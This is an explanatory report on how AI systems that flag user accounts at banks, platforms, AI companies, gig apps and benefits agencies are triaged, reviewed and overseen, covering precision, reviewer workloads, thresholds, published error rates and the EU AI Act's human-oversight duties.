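# Human review, escalation and incident reporting for AI systems that flag accounts

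## What an account-flagging system does and what counts as an incident

An account-flagging system is software that monitors the accounts on a service and marks, or flags, those whose activity may break a rule or signal harm. Banks use these systems to look for fraud and money laundering, social platforms for abuse, AI companies for users who plan violence, gig-work platforms for drivers who cheat, and benefits agencies for false claims. The operator is the organisation that runs the software and acts on its flags. A flag is only a suspicion. A trained member of staff, the reviewer, may then examine the account and decide what should happen to it, but sometimes the software locks the account before anyone has reviewed it.

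### What goes in, what comes out, what follows

Account-flagging systems examine whatever passes through an account, such as messages, uploaded files, payments, taxi routes or the details of a benefit claim. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the tools used by OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT. They include classifiers, which sort content into categories; reasoning models; blocklists; and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. OpenAI applies these tools to both what users write and how they behave, because a message that looks harmless alone can be part of a worrying pattern across one long conversation or several. The company made a similar point about scams and influence campaigns in October 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. Some cases start with reports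 from other users or notices from outside the company, which OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists among its sources.

An account-flagging system outputs a score, a category or a bare mark. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the British ministry that pays benefits, uses a model that produces a score. People who have just claimed Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance on their first payment. The model takes in live data from the claim and, according to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, outputs the probability that the request is fraudulent. Somebody has to choose a threshold for flagging. Requests that score above it are flagged and go to DWP staff for review, according to the barristers' magazine Counsel.

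A flag can identify someone who may need help, rather than someone suspected of wrongdoing. The tool in DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* analyses the text of claimants' messages to their case managers and flags those that may indicate a risk of harm, so that claimants in trouble get an answer sooner. Flagging by hand used to take more than 24 hours. Case managers can still add or remove a flag after reading a message.

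After the system flags an account, the operator may do nothing, or a reviewer may look at the account. The operator may take an enforcement action, which at OpenAI can mean warning the user, limiting their ability to share content or closing the account. It may also make a referral, which means reporting the user to an outside authority such as the police.

As of mid-2025, OpenAI referred roughly 15 to 30 cases of suspected violence a year to law enforcement, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*. The company reported over 200 referrals for the third quarter of 2026 alone but gave no baseline for comparison, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. OpenAI says it has strengthened its protocols in the meantime, so a lower bar for referral probably explains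 part of the rise, but outsiders can't tell how much without the number of flags or reviewed accounts. OpenAI reports child sexual exploitation far more often. Its *Trust & transparency* page counts 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, all to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for them.

### Five kinds of operator

At an AI company, concern about an account usually starts with a conversation. According to Mint, a teenager in Texas had ChatGPT role-play a shooting at his school and uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself with a gun. OpenAI staff debated whether this was fantasy or preparation, and the company's leaders decided not to call the police. The staff who spoke to the Journal knew of no violence by him since.

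A social platform deals mostly with posts and pictures. When someone uploads an image that hash-matching identifies as a known picture of child abuse, the platform can remove it, close the account and report the user with very little doubt about what the picture is.

Banks deal with less clear cases. For example, a student's account might receive eleven transfers from strangers and send most of the money abroad the same afternoon. Monitoring software flags this as possible money laundering, and an analyst has to decide whether to freeze the account or file a report with the financial-crime authorities. The student may be laundering money knowingly, may have been tricked into it, or may be collecting payments for a ski trip.

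In gig work, Uber used systems to look for drivers who took needless detours to inflate the fare or accepted trips they did not mean to complete, and it suspended some of those flagged, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

The benefits agency, DWP, paid 1.4 million Universal Credit advances, worth £0.8 billion, in the year to March 2025. It estimates that fraud and error accounted for between £0 and £60 million of that. Even at the top of that range, more than 90% of the money went to people entitled to it.

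The EU AI Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops an AI system and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that buys its fraud software from a vendor is a deployer. A company that builds its own can be both, with the duties of each.

### Wrong flags and missed accounts

An account-flagging system can flag an account that has done nothing wrong, or miss one it should have flagged. The first error lowers precision, the share of flagged accounts that the system was right to flag, and the second lowers recall, the share of accounts deserving a flag that get one. Lowering the threshold for a flag usually improves recall and harms precision. The base rate, the share of all accounts that really have the property in question, matters as much as either measure, because when real cases are rare, even a good system can produce mostly wrong flags.

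A wrong flag harms the account holder, and how badly depends on what the operator does with it. If a reviewer dismisses the flag within a minute, the user has lost a little privacy and will probably never know. When the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber in August 2026, its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said of suspended drivers, "From one moment to the next they no longer had any income." A mistaken referral to the police can be worse still. Mint reports that OpenAI worries about the distress to a young person and their family when the police arrive unannounced.

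DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the same model, reports one such harm, a median delay of one day for people whose requests the model flagged and staff then approved. The department calls this minimal. That may be true, but people ask for an advance because they cannot otherwise pay their bills, and a median doesn't show how long the longest delays were. The figure also excludes honest claimants whom staff turned down.

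Wrong flags can also affect some groups more than others. The assessment compares how often the model flags each group with how often those flags turn out to be correct. Claimants under 35 were flagged more often than those aged 35 to 44, and their flags were more often correct, which DWP takes as a sign that the model is finding real fraud. Some other age groups were also flagged more often, but their flags were less often correct. Non-UK nationals were flagged more often than UK nationals, while staff rejected flagged requests at an equivalent rate in both groups, so a larger share of all non-UK applicants were wrongly flagged and checked. DWP decided to retrain the model and keep using it in the meantime.

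All these figures depend on reviewers' judgement, because DWP counts a flag as correct when a member of staff refuses the payment. If the reviewer refuses a payment by mistake, the flag still counts as correct.

When the system misses an account, the harm falls on the victim of an attack, the taxpayer or, where the danger is self-harm, the user. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report of safeguards that did not do what families were relying on them to do. The operator may also lose money through theft or lawsuits. These errors are hard to count because an account that nobody flagged leaves no case to review, so an operator has to check accounts that the system did not pick out. DWP does a version of this by sending staff a random control group of requests along with the flagged ones. From the comparison, it concludes that the model is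 about three times better than chance at finding fraud.

A miss can also happen after the software has flagged an account. Seal (2026) reports in *OpenAI flagged, banned Canada mass shooting suspect months before attack* that OpenAI flagged and banned the account of the suspect in the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada about eight months before the attack but did not tell the police.

### Two things called "incident"

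People who work on these systems use the word "incident" for two kinds of event. One is a danger that the system detects in a user's conduct, such as a threat, a fraud or a plan for an attack, and the operator has to decide whether to make a referral. The other is a failure of the flagging software or the review process around it, which the operator may have to report to a regulator. The EU AI Act uses "serious incident" in the second sense, to mean an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the harms listed in Article 3(49), such as death.

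The Uber case includes both kinds of incident. A driver padding his fares is an incident in the first sense. Uber's handling of such drivers is an incident in the second, and the AI incidents monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, lists it under the heading *Uber Fined €825 Million for Automated Driver Account Suspensions Without Due Process* (2026). (Software wrote the summary, and the OECD warns readers not to take the monitor's entries as its official view.) The regulator objected to the lack of a person in the process and of proper notice to the drivers, not to a software crash or miscount. The software may have run exactly as its designers intended.

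A single case can involve both a dangerous user and a failure of the review process. IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her* describes a lawsuit against OpenAI by a San Francisco woman, "Jane Doe". She alleges that the company's tools flagged her former partner's account over "mass casualty weapons", that the company briefly suspended it, and that a human review then restored it. In November 2025 she reported his abuse to OpenAI. By January 2026, according to the suit, he was under arrest on four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. These are one side's claims. If they are true, the man's conduct was a danger that raised the question of a police referral, and restoring his account was a review failure that called for its own investigation. A referral would not fix the review process, and Jane Doe would still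 need a warning even if the process were fixed.

### Where the person comes in

Operators bring people into the process at different points, and one operator can use a different arrangement for each kind of action.

The most cautious arrangement is "human in the loop", in which a person decides before the system's output takes effect. Under the Advances Model, a DWP employee approves or declines every request that the model refers. The employee does not see the risk score or know that a model made the referral. DWP says it aims to counter human bias this way. The design should also help reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, because the employee has no machine verdict to rely on.

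OpenAI also places itself here in its April 2026 statement, which says that trained staff assess a flagged account or conversation in context. Its content-moderation page, updated six days later, says only that the team "may review" flagged content, which leaves room for some enforcement without a reviewer.

Other systems act at once and a person checks afterwards. This makes sense when even an hour's delay could do damage, as with a stolen bank card. Uber describes its fraud suspensions in roughly these terms, saying they were usually short and that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review. But a suspended driver loses fares from the first hour, whatever a reviewer finds later. CNIL, the French data-protection authority, worked on the case with the Dutch regulator. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the Dutch regulator rejected Uber's argument and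 treated even the temporary suspension as a decision in its own right, which no person had made.

The cheapest arrangement is to have a person review a decision only if the user appeals. According to the regulator, computers alone permanently deactivated some Uber drivers with low customer ratings. If so, those drivers could reach a person only by disputing the result. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivation. It says 126 drivers in Europe were deactivated for low ratings in 2021, and it will appeal against the fine. Whoever wins, under this arrangement anyone who does not know how to complain, or gives up halfway, gets no review.

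It can be hard to tell from outside which arrangement an operator really has, even when employees must approve each decision. In 2021 a Dutch court accepted that Uber's deactivations for fraud were human decisions because two employees of its risk team had to agree on each one, as WageIndicator's *UBER BV / Uber drivers (deactivation of drivers' accounts)* records. Two years later, however, the appeal court treated dismissals of drivers as automated, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

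### The path of a flag

Few flags travel the whole of the path below. It follows the first arrangement; in the other two, enforcement comes before review.

1. The system takes in activity, scores it and flags an account. A complaint from another user can also open a case.
2. The operator triages the flag, which means sorting it by urgency and seriousness before anyone examines it fully, and puts it in a queue.
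3. A reviewer examines the account in context and dismisses the flag, decides what to do about it, or passes it on.
4. Passing it on is escalation: the case goes to someone inside the organisation with more expertise or authority. The case record goes with it, showing the evidence, who saw it, what they decided, when and why.
5. The operator takes an enforcement action, such as a warning, restriction, suspension or ban, or leaves the account alone.
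6. If the danger to others looks serious enough, or the law demands it, the operator makes a referral to the police or another authority.
7. The operator notifies the user, who can appeal, and restores the account if the appeal succeeds.
8. Across many flags, the operator watches for signs that the system or the review has itself gone wrong, and contains the failure when it finds one.
9. The operator reports that failure to whoever is entitled to know: a regulator, its customers or the public.

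## How flags become a queue that people can review

An operator with millions of accounts may have only a few dozen reviewers. A reviewer who spends twelve minutes on each flag gets through about thirty in a six-hour day. The operator therefore has to turn the raw signals into a list short enough for the reviewers to finish, with the worst cases near the top.

### From signal to reviewer

The system starts with signals, which are facts about an account that might point to trouble. At a bank, these include payments and their background. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a paper on anti-money-laundering (AML) work, lists the type of customer, their industry, notes from when they opened the account, and any earlier alerts (the banks' word for flags). For example, a student who receives eleven transfers from strangers looks less suspicious if the bank knows she is treasurer of the ski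 club.

The software combines the signals into a score. Some systems apply fixed rules, such as flagging every cash deposit above a certain amount, and others use a model trained on past cases. A probability of fraud, such as the one DWP's model produces, is calibrated if about two of every 100 requests that score 2% are fraudulent. Many scores can't be read as probabilities, and a 0.9 may show only that an account looks worse than one with a 0.8. Accounts that score above the threshold go on to the next step.

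One account can set off many flags. Three detectors may pick up the same conversation and five users may report it, so the operator merges these flags into a single case so that reviewers don't repeat each other's work. Merging can make the queue much shorter. In the second half of 2025, TikTok received 56,549 user reports of illegal hate speech, which covered only 30,128 separate pieces of content, according to Social Media Today.

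*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, defines a case as one combination of item and type of harm, so a post that fifty people report as a threat is one case, or two if they also report it as a scam. Further reports of the same harm don't count once the platform has made a final decision. Ignoring those reports is sensible for counting errors but risky for running a queue of accounts, because an account that a reviewer cleared in March can do something new in April.

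A reasonable way to start ranking flags is to multiply the probability that each flag is right by the harm that would result if it is, and then move up any case that delay would make worse. For example, a 2% chance that someone will attack a school tomorrow should come ahead of a 90% chance that someone is selling fake trainers.

Ranking alerts by a single convenient number can be a serious mistake. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a bank's system for finding money mules, people who move stolen money through their own accounts. The bank's analysts noticed that some high-risk alerts involved only small sums, because the suspicious behaviour had started but the bad payments had not. A queue ranked by amount would put these alerts near the bottom. The analysts said they could watch such accounts for a few weeks, since flagged accounts often turned bad within that time.

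The law also sets part of the order. Article 22 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, gives priority to reports from "trusted flaggers". *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) explains that these are organisations that have expertise in illegal content and approval from a national authority.

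Under strict ranking, reviewers may never reach the flags at the bottom of the list if urgent ones keep arriving. An operator can set a maximum wait for every flag, or reserve some reviewer time for random picks from the bottom. The random picks also help the operator check whether the ranking is any good.

Finally, the operator assigns the case to someone with any language skills or specialist training needed to understand it. Each requirement splits the queue. A team of twenty might have two people who read Hungarian, and if both are busy, a threat in Hungarian waits even when their colleagues are free. The largest platforms in the EU must publish details of their moderators' linguistic expertise, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

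### Why most flags are wrong when danger is rare

Three numbers determine the precision of a flagging system. Let b be the base rate, r the recall, and f the false-positive rate, which is the share of innocent accounts that the system flags. Then:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The top line is the share of all accounts that the system rightly flags. The bottom line adds the share that it wrongly flags.

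Suppose an AI company has 10 million accounts, and 100 of them belong to dangerous people. Its system flags 90% of the dangerous accounts (its recall) and only 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). The review queue then contains 90 dangerous accounts and about 10,000 harmless ones. That is a precision of about 0.9%, or 111 harmless accounts for every dangerous one.

Nothing is wrong with the software in this example. If the same company used an equally good system to look for fraud, and 10,000 accounts were fraudulent, the system would flag 9,000 accounts correctly and 9,990 incorrectly, a precision of 47%.

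Laboratory results are also hard to apply in practice because the base rate differs. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) tested models for spotting suspicious accounts on synthetic data in which 20% of accounts were suspicious. At one setting, a model caught 60% of the suspicious accounts and flagged 15% of the innocent ones, so half its alerts were right. According to the paper, that share would be lower in production data, where suspicious accounts are far rarer. If one account in a hundred were suspicious and the model caught and wrongly flagged accounts at the same rates, about 4% of its alerts would be right.

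### How many reviewers the queue needs

Suppose the AI company's 10,090 flags arrive over one month and each takes 12 minutes to review. The queue needs 2,018 hours of work. If each reviewer has 120 working hours a month, after leave, training and meetings, the company needs 16.8 reviewers. Seventeen could do it, but with almost no slack. If the company plans for reviewers to spend 80% of those hours on flags, it needs about 21.

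The four extra people keep the waiting time down, though they may look wasteful. Flags arrive unevenly, and reviewers can't save spare time from a quiet hour for a busy one. A team that is already fully occupied has no time to clear the backlog from one burst of flags, so the backlog is still there when the next burst arrives.

Queueing theory gives a simple formula for a single reviewer whose flags arrive at random and vary in how long they take. The average wait is the average review time multiplied by u / (1 − u), where u is the share of working time that the reviewer is busy. For 12-minute flags this gives:

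| Share of time busy | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|
| 80% | 48 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 48 minutes |
| 95% | 3 hours 48 minutes |
| 99% | about 20 hours |

These are working hours, so the wait in the last row is more than three six-hour days. A team that shares one queue has shorter waits, because whoever is free takes the next flag, but waits still rise steeply as the team nears full capacity.

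Seventeen reviewers have 2,040 hours a month, only 22 more than they need. If one month brings 10% more flags than usual, they finish the month about 180 hours behind. With 22 spare hours a month, they need about eight months to catch up. Twenty-one reviewers could review all the extra flags within the month. Much larger surges happen. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that more than doubled the number of false positives for a "very brief period" in late 2025.

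A system can produce more alerts than any team could review. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) estimates the workload from alerts on mobile payments, using hypothetical figures of 20 minutes per alert and six productive hours per shift. In one scenario, the rule-based system produces about 533,000 alerts a day, which would require nearly 30,000 analysts. According to the paper, analysts with too many alerts to review end up picking them arbitrarily, which biases the choice of whom to investigate.

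An operator in this position can raise the threshold, improve the system, hire people or let software make more of the decisions. If it does none of these, some flags go unread.

### What the reviewer's check adds

Suppose a reviewer at the AI company recognises 95% of the dangerous accounts in the queue and clears 98% of the harmless ones. About 85 of the 90 dangerous accounts and 200 of the 10,000 harmless ones then go on to the next stage, so about 30% of the roughly 285 accounts that reach it are dangerous.

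The review has raised precision from 0.9% to 30% with twelve minutes' work. Seven in ten of the 285 people whose cases move forward are still harmless, so an operator that banned them all, or reported them all to the police, would mostly punish innocent people. The reviewers also missed four or five dangerous users, in addition to the ten the software had missed.

This calculation assumes that human and machine errors are independent, meaning that a reviewer is no more likely to misjudge a harmless account the software wrongly flagged than any other harmless account. That assumption often fails because the same features mislead both. A classifier may flag a novelist who asks a chatbot how her character would plan a shooting, and a tired reviewer who sees only an extract from the conversation may make the same mistake. If reviewers clear 90% of the false flags instead of 98%, about 1,000 harmless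 accounts go forward and precision drops to 8%.

Errors also coincide when everyone works from the same instructions. Agarwal and colleagues describe this problem on platforms, where the people who check the quality of decisions share a rulebook, training and tools with the system they are checking. If they all misread a rule the same way, auditors will record the shared mistakes as correct decisions. Automation bias makes reviewers even more likely to repeat the machine's errors.

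An operator should measure its reviewers on cases that the software flagged. A reviewer who clears 98% of ordinary accounts may do much worse on the odd-looking ones that fill the queue.

### Choosing a threshold

If the two kinds of error cost the same, an operator with calibrated scores should flag every account that is more likely than not to be a real case. The costs are rarely equal. Suppose that the account has a probability p of being a real case. Flagging it costs, on average, (1 − p) times the cost of a wrong flag, and leaving it alone costs p times the cost of a miss. Flagging is the cheaper choice when:

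p > cost of a wrong flag / (cost of a wrong flag + cost of a miss)

If a wrong flag costs a bank £20 in staff time and annoyance, and a missed fraud costs £980, the bank should send any account with more than a 2% chance of fraud to a reviewer, because 20 / (20 + 980) is 2%. Freezing the account immediately needs a higher threshold. If a freeze costs an innocent customer £500 on average, because payments such as rent bounce, the threshold is about 34%. The same score can therefore justify a review but not a freeze, and a system that uses one threshold for both probably has the wrong threshold for one of them.

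The formula assumes that the probabilities are accurate and that acting on a real case prevents the loss, which it may not. It also doesn't account for whether anyone has time to review the flags. If the threshold produces more flags than the team can review, the operator has to raise the threshold or accept a backlog.

Violence is harder because people don't agree on how to weigh a death against a stranger reading someone's private conversations. The operator still has to pick a number, and its choice implies a ratio between the two harms. An AI company that accepts 111 wrong flags for each right one is acting as if a missed attacker is at least 111 times as bad as a wrong flag. Most people would accept that ratio if a wrong flag led to a twelve-minute review, but many would reject it if it led to armed police at the door.

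As the company lowers the threshold further, each additional dangerous user it catches usually comes with more wrong flags. Suppose it could raise its recall from 90% to 95% by accepting a false-positive rate of 0.5% instead of 0.1%. It would catch five additional dangerous users, but it would also have about 50,000 wrong flags to review each month, which would take 84 people with no slack instead of 17. Hiring the extra 67 might be worth it for five lives, but they might catch more dangerous users if the company had them investigate the best leads for longer.

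### Looking among the accounts nobody flagged

An operator can estimate precision from its own queue by checking what share of its flags were right. To estimate recall, it also has to check unflagged accounts. Otherwise it can't tell a system that catches 90% of dangerous users from one that catches 10%.

A random sample, like DWP's control group, can work well when real cases are fairly common, but it works badly for rare dangers. In the AI company's case, ten dangerous users remain among nearly 10 million unflagged accounts. Reviewing a random sample of 10,000 would take another 2,000 hours, and the sample would have about a 1% chance of including any of the ten.

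Finding no real cases in a sample would prove very little. By a standard statistical rule, if a sample of n accounts contains none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. With a sample of 10,000, there could still be as many as 3,000 missed users, which would make recall 3% instead of 90%.

A better plan is to sample more heavily where misses are likely, such as just below the threshold. If reviewers check a random one in ten accounts in that band, each real case they find represents about ten in the band. The operator should still sample some of the lowest-scoring accounts, because a system that doesn't recognise a new kind of threat will give it a low score.

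Complaints from users can also help, because confirmed reports set a minimum for the number of misses, as Agarwal and colleagues show. If users report 40 dangerous accounts that the system had the evidence to flag but didn't, and reviewers confirm them all, the system missed at least 40. If it caught 90, its recall is at most 90 / 130, or 69%. If as many as a fifth of the confirmations might be mistaken, the minimum falls to 32 misses and the maximum recall rises to 74%.

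This holds however few people complain, since unreported misses could only lower the true recall. It does require that the reports concern the same group of accounts and that reviewers apply the same standard as before. A low number of complaints doesn't show that the system is working, because victims may not know whom to tell.

The results of sampling also depend on the people who label the sample. Meta uses labelled samples to estimate "prevalence", or how common each kind of violation is. Its estimate for adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow.

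### What banks and platforms report

The most commonly repeated figure for banks is that 95% of money-laundering alerts are false. The trade magazine Retail Banker International makes clear that this is an estimate, and the figure applies to traditional rule-based systems. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* cites industry estimates above 95%. Neither number comes from a count across banks, so they are best read as a rough indication that false alerts greatly outnumber real ones.

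The term "false positive rate" can easily mislead because it has more than one definition. MemberCheck, which sells compliance software, defines a bank's rate as the share of alerts that staff clear without reporting the customer to the authorities. This is one minus precision, and it divides by the number of alerts, whereas the formula above divides by the number of innocent accounts. The AI company's system would score 99.1% on the banks' measure and 0.1% on the statisticians'. The banks' measure also relies on the analyst's verdict, so a launderer whom the analyst wrongly clears counts as a false alert.

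Some systems do much better than 5% precision. The money-mule system in *Detection, Attribution, Narration* had a yield rate of over 89% in production, against 61% for the five rule-based reports the bank already used. A higher yield means fewer false positives reach the analysts. These were targeted searches for one kind of offender, which may be why even the old rules did far better than the usual estimate. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of anti-money-laundering tools, describes a test at DNB, a Norwegian bank, in which a model cut manual reviews by 51% and detected 80% of suspicious cases. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the missed 20% were.

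Social platforms publish more, but their figures mostly concern content rather than accounts. TikTok's EU report for July to December 2025, quoted by Social Media Today, lists about 112 million removals. Automated systems acted on 93.8% of the violating content without human review, and TikTok says 97.6% of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". The other 2.4% would be about 2.5 million mistakes in six months. According to Agarwal and colleagues, platforms usually get such a figure by having experts check a random sample of decisions, and "correct" means correct under the platform's own rules.

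TikTok's figure is far higher than the banks' partly because the two measure different things. The banks' 5% is the share of flags upheld after an investigation. TikTok's 97.6% covers content that software scored with enough confidence to act on without human review. A violation can also be visible in a video itself, which isn't true of a bank transfer.

Comparisons over time are just as tricky. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gave 27.8 million removals and an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. The total for the next six months was about four times as high, but it included comments for the first time, as Global Dating Insights' *TikTok* notes. The later accuracy rate of 97.6% implies three times the error rate, but it covers only automated decisions. For the first half of 2026, Drecksler (2026), of the newsletter Shopifreaks, reports about 104 million removals, 94.1%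 of them automated.

TikTok's worldwide figures suggest more mistakes. In the first quarter of 2026, it removed 184.0 million videos, 178.0 million of them by automation, and reinstated 8.8 million after further review, according to IT-Online's *TikTok removed over 1-million SA videos in Q1* (2026). The reinstated videos equal 4.8% of removals, twice the error rate in the EU report. The two rates don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different places, periods and kinds of content, and some of the reinstated videos may have been removed in an earlier quarter.

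Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) defines "enforcement precision" as correct removals divided by all removals. Meta reports precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was a mistake. It also says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all the content people produced. Both figures count the same errors, but the second is much lower because its denominator includes hundreds of billions of harmless posts.

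The DSA requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, and since July 2025 they have had to use common templates. Trujillo and colleagues collected the results from the first reports in that format, which cover July to December 2025:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100.0% | 96.0% | 52.0% |
| Instagram | 100.0% | 97.0% | 73.0% |
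| LinkedIn | 99.0% | 98.0% | 87.0% |
| Pinterest | 92.0% | 96.0% | 93.0% |
| Snapchat | 84.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

The platforms reported these numbers themselves, and the recall figures are the most doubtful. TikTok's recall equals its automated share of removals, 93.8%, so it probably measures how much of the content TikTok removed was caught by software. If so, it excludes everything TikTok never found. YouTube's 0.15% is so far below the 99.96% for its ads that it may use a different definition altogether. Facebook's 52% is much lower than TikTok's figure, but that could be because Facebook made a more honest attempt to count what its software missed.

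Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is even less informative when violations are rare. Facebook's reported accuracy rounds to 100%, but its recall is 52%. If the AI company's system flagged nobody, it would miss all 100 dangerous users and still be 99.999% accurate.

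## What the reviewer must be able to decide, and what the law requires

Human review improves on the software only if the reviewer can reach a different answer and have it take effect. If she sees only a score, or if clearing an account gets her into trouble, her approval delays the process and puts her name on the record without providing a second opinion.

### What makes a review more than a signature

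A reviewer needs context, such as the rest of a conversation or the account's history. She also needs to see the system's reason for flagging the account so that she can check it.

The time the reviewer needs depends on the case. Twelve minutes may be plenty for one odd payment but far too little for a three-month conversation. She should be able to hold a case open while she asks for a document or a translation.

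The reviewer's training should cover the operator's rules, the subject matter and the system's tendencies. If a classifier often mistakes fiction for real plans, reviewers should know that.

The reviewer needs the authority to overrule the system on her own judgement and to undo anything it has already done to the account. She has less authority than it appears if she needs a manager's permission to clear an account but not to confirm a flag.

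Finally, the reviewer must not suffer for overriding the system. She tends to be blamed more for clearing a fraudulent driver, because her name is on the decision, than for confirming the suspension of an honest one, who may never manage to complain. An operator that counts overrides as errors, or pays by the number of cases closed, pushes her further towards agreeing with the system.

### One driver, two reviews

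Suppose a ride-hailing app flags a driver because 14 of his trips in one week ran at least 30% longer than the suggested route. The system gives him a fraud score of 0.93 and proposes a suspension.

In a proper review, the reviewer opens the 14 trips on a map and sees that 11 of them leave the suggested route at the same bridge. Other drivers made the same detour that week, and the city's roadworks page confirms that the bridge was closed. She asks the driver about the other three trips. He replies that one passenger wanted to stop at a pharmacy and that he got lost twice. No passenger complained. She clears the account, writes down why, and tells the engineers that their map data lacked the closure, which has probably caused other drivers to be flagged too. The review takes her 25 minutes, plus the wait for his reply.

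In a review that is only a formality, the reviewer sees a driver number, the words "high fraud risk" and two buttons. Confirming the flag takes one click, while clearing the driver requires a written justification and a manager's approval. The reviewer has a target of 60 cases an hour and confirms the flag. A second employee, who can see that decision, also confirms it.

The company's records now show that two people agreed to suspend the driver. Unless the company also logs what each of them opened and how long they spent, an outsider can't tell whether they considered the decision carefully.

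### Human oversight in the AI Act

The EU AI Act's human oversight duties apply only to systems that it classes as high-risk. The provider must build the system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer must assign people to do so.

In the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, paragraph 1 requires providers to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, the purpose of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 ties the amount of oversight to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

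Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies and malfunctions;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system in a given case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

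Point (d) is the authority to overrule the system. Point (b) is much weaker, because someone can know all about automation bias and still suffer from it. Point (c) is hard to reconcile with DWP's practice of hiding the model's score from the staff who decide on benefit advances. The Act does not govern how a British ministry handles British claims, but an EU agency might want to copy the practice. It probably could, because the people who oversee the system need not be the people who decide each case, and the words "as appropriate" allow some flexibility.

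Paragraph 5 is the only part of Article 14 that requires people to confirm individual results. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately verify the match before the deployer acts on it. Some police and border uses are exempt. For other high-risk systems, a deployer might satisfy Article 14 by having someone who monitors the system as a whole and can stop it.

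Article 26 sets out what deployers must do:

- Paragraph 1: use the system according to the provider's instructions.
- Paragraph 2: assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- Paragraph 3: comply with any duties under other laws as well. The deployer stays free to organise its own staff.
- Paragraph 4: make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative.
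- Paragraph 5: monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if it appears to present a risk. Serious incidents also trigger a report, which Article 73 governs on the provider's side.
- Paragraph 6: keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.
- Paragraph 7: as an employer, tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work.
- Paragraph 8: as a public authority, register its use of the system.
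- Paragraph 9: use the provider's information in any data-protection impact assessment.
- Paragraph 10: as a police force, get authorisation for certain searches of recorded biometric data.
- Paragraph 11: tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about them.
- Paragraph 12: cooperate with the authorities.

Article 26(2) explicitly covers training and authority. "Support" could include enough time, though Article 26 sets no minimum. The article also does not protect a reviewer whose employer punishes her for overruling the system. A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower figure.

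### Which flagging systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. The best guide to its meaning is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published for consultation in May 2026. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose the provider intends for it. Adding a human reviewer does not change that purpose, so a high-risk system remains high-risk and its operator must still meet the oversight duties.

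**Benefits agencies.** Point 5(a) of Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits. The European Commission gives an example very close to account flagging, a system that flags benefit applications with irregularities or signs of fraud for a case handler to investigate. The Commission treats it as high-risk because the flag determines who faces further scrutiny, delay, suspension or possible refusal. By that reasoning, an EU version of DWP's advances model would be high-risk even though staff make every decision.

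**Gig-work platforms.** Point 4(b) covers systems that help decide the terms or the end of a working relationship, or that monitor and evaluate workers. It also applies to self-employed people who work through platforms. In another of the Commission's examples, an online tutoring platform suspends a tutor for a month when her performance score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks, and permanently deactivates her account if the low ratings persist. The Commission counts this as ending the working relationship, and says long or frequent suspensions may have a similar effect.

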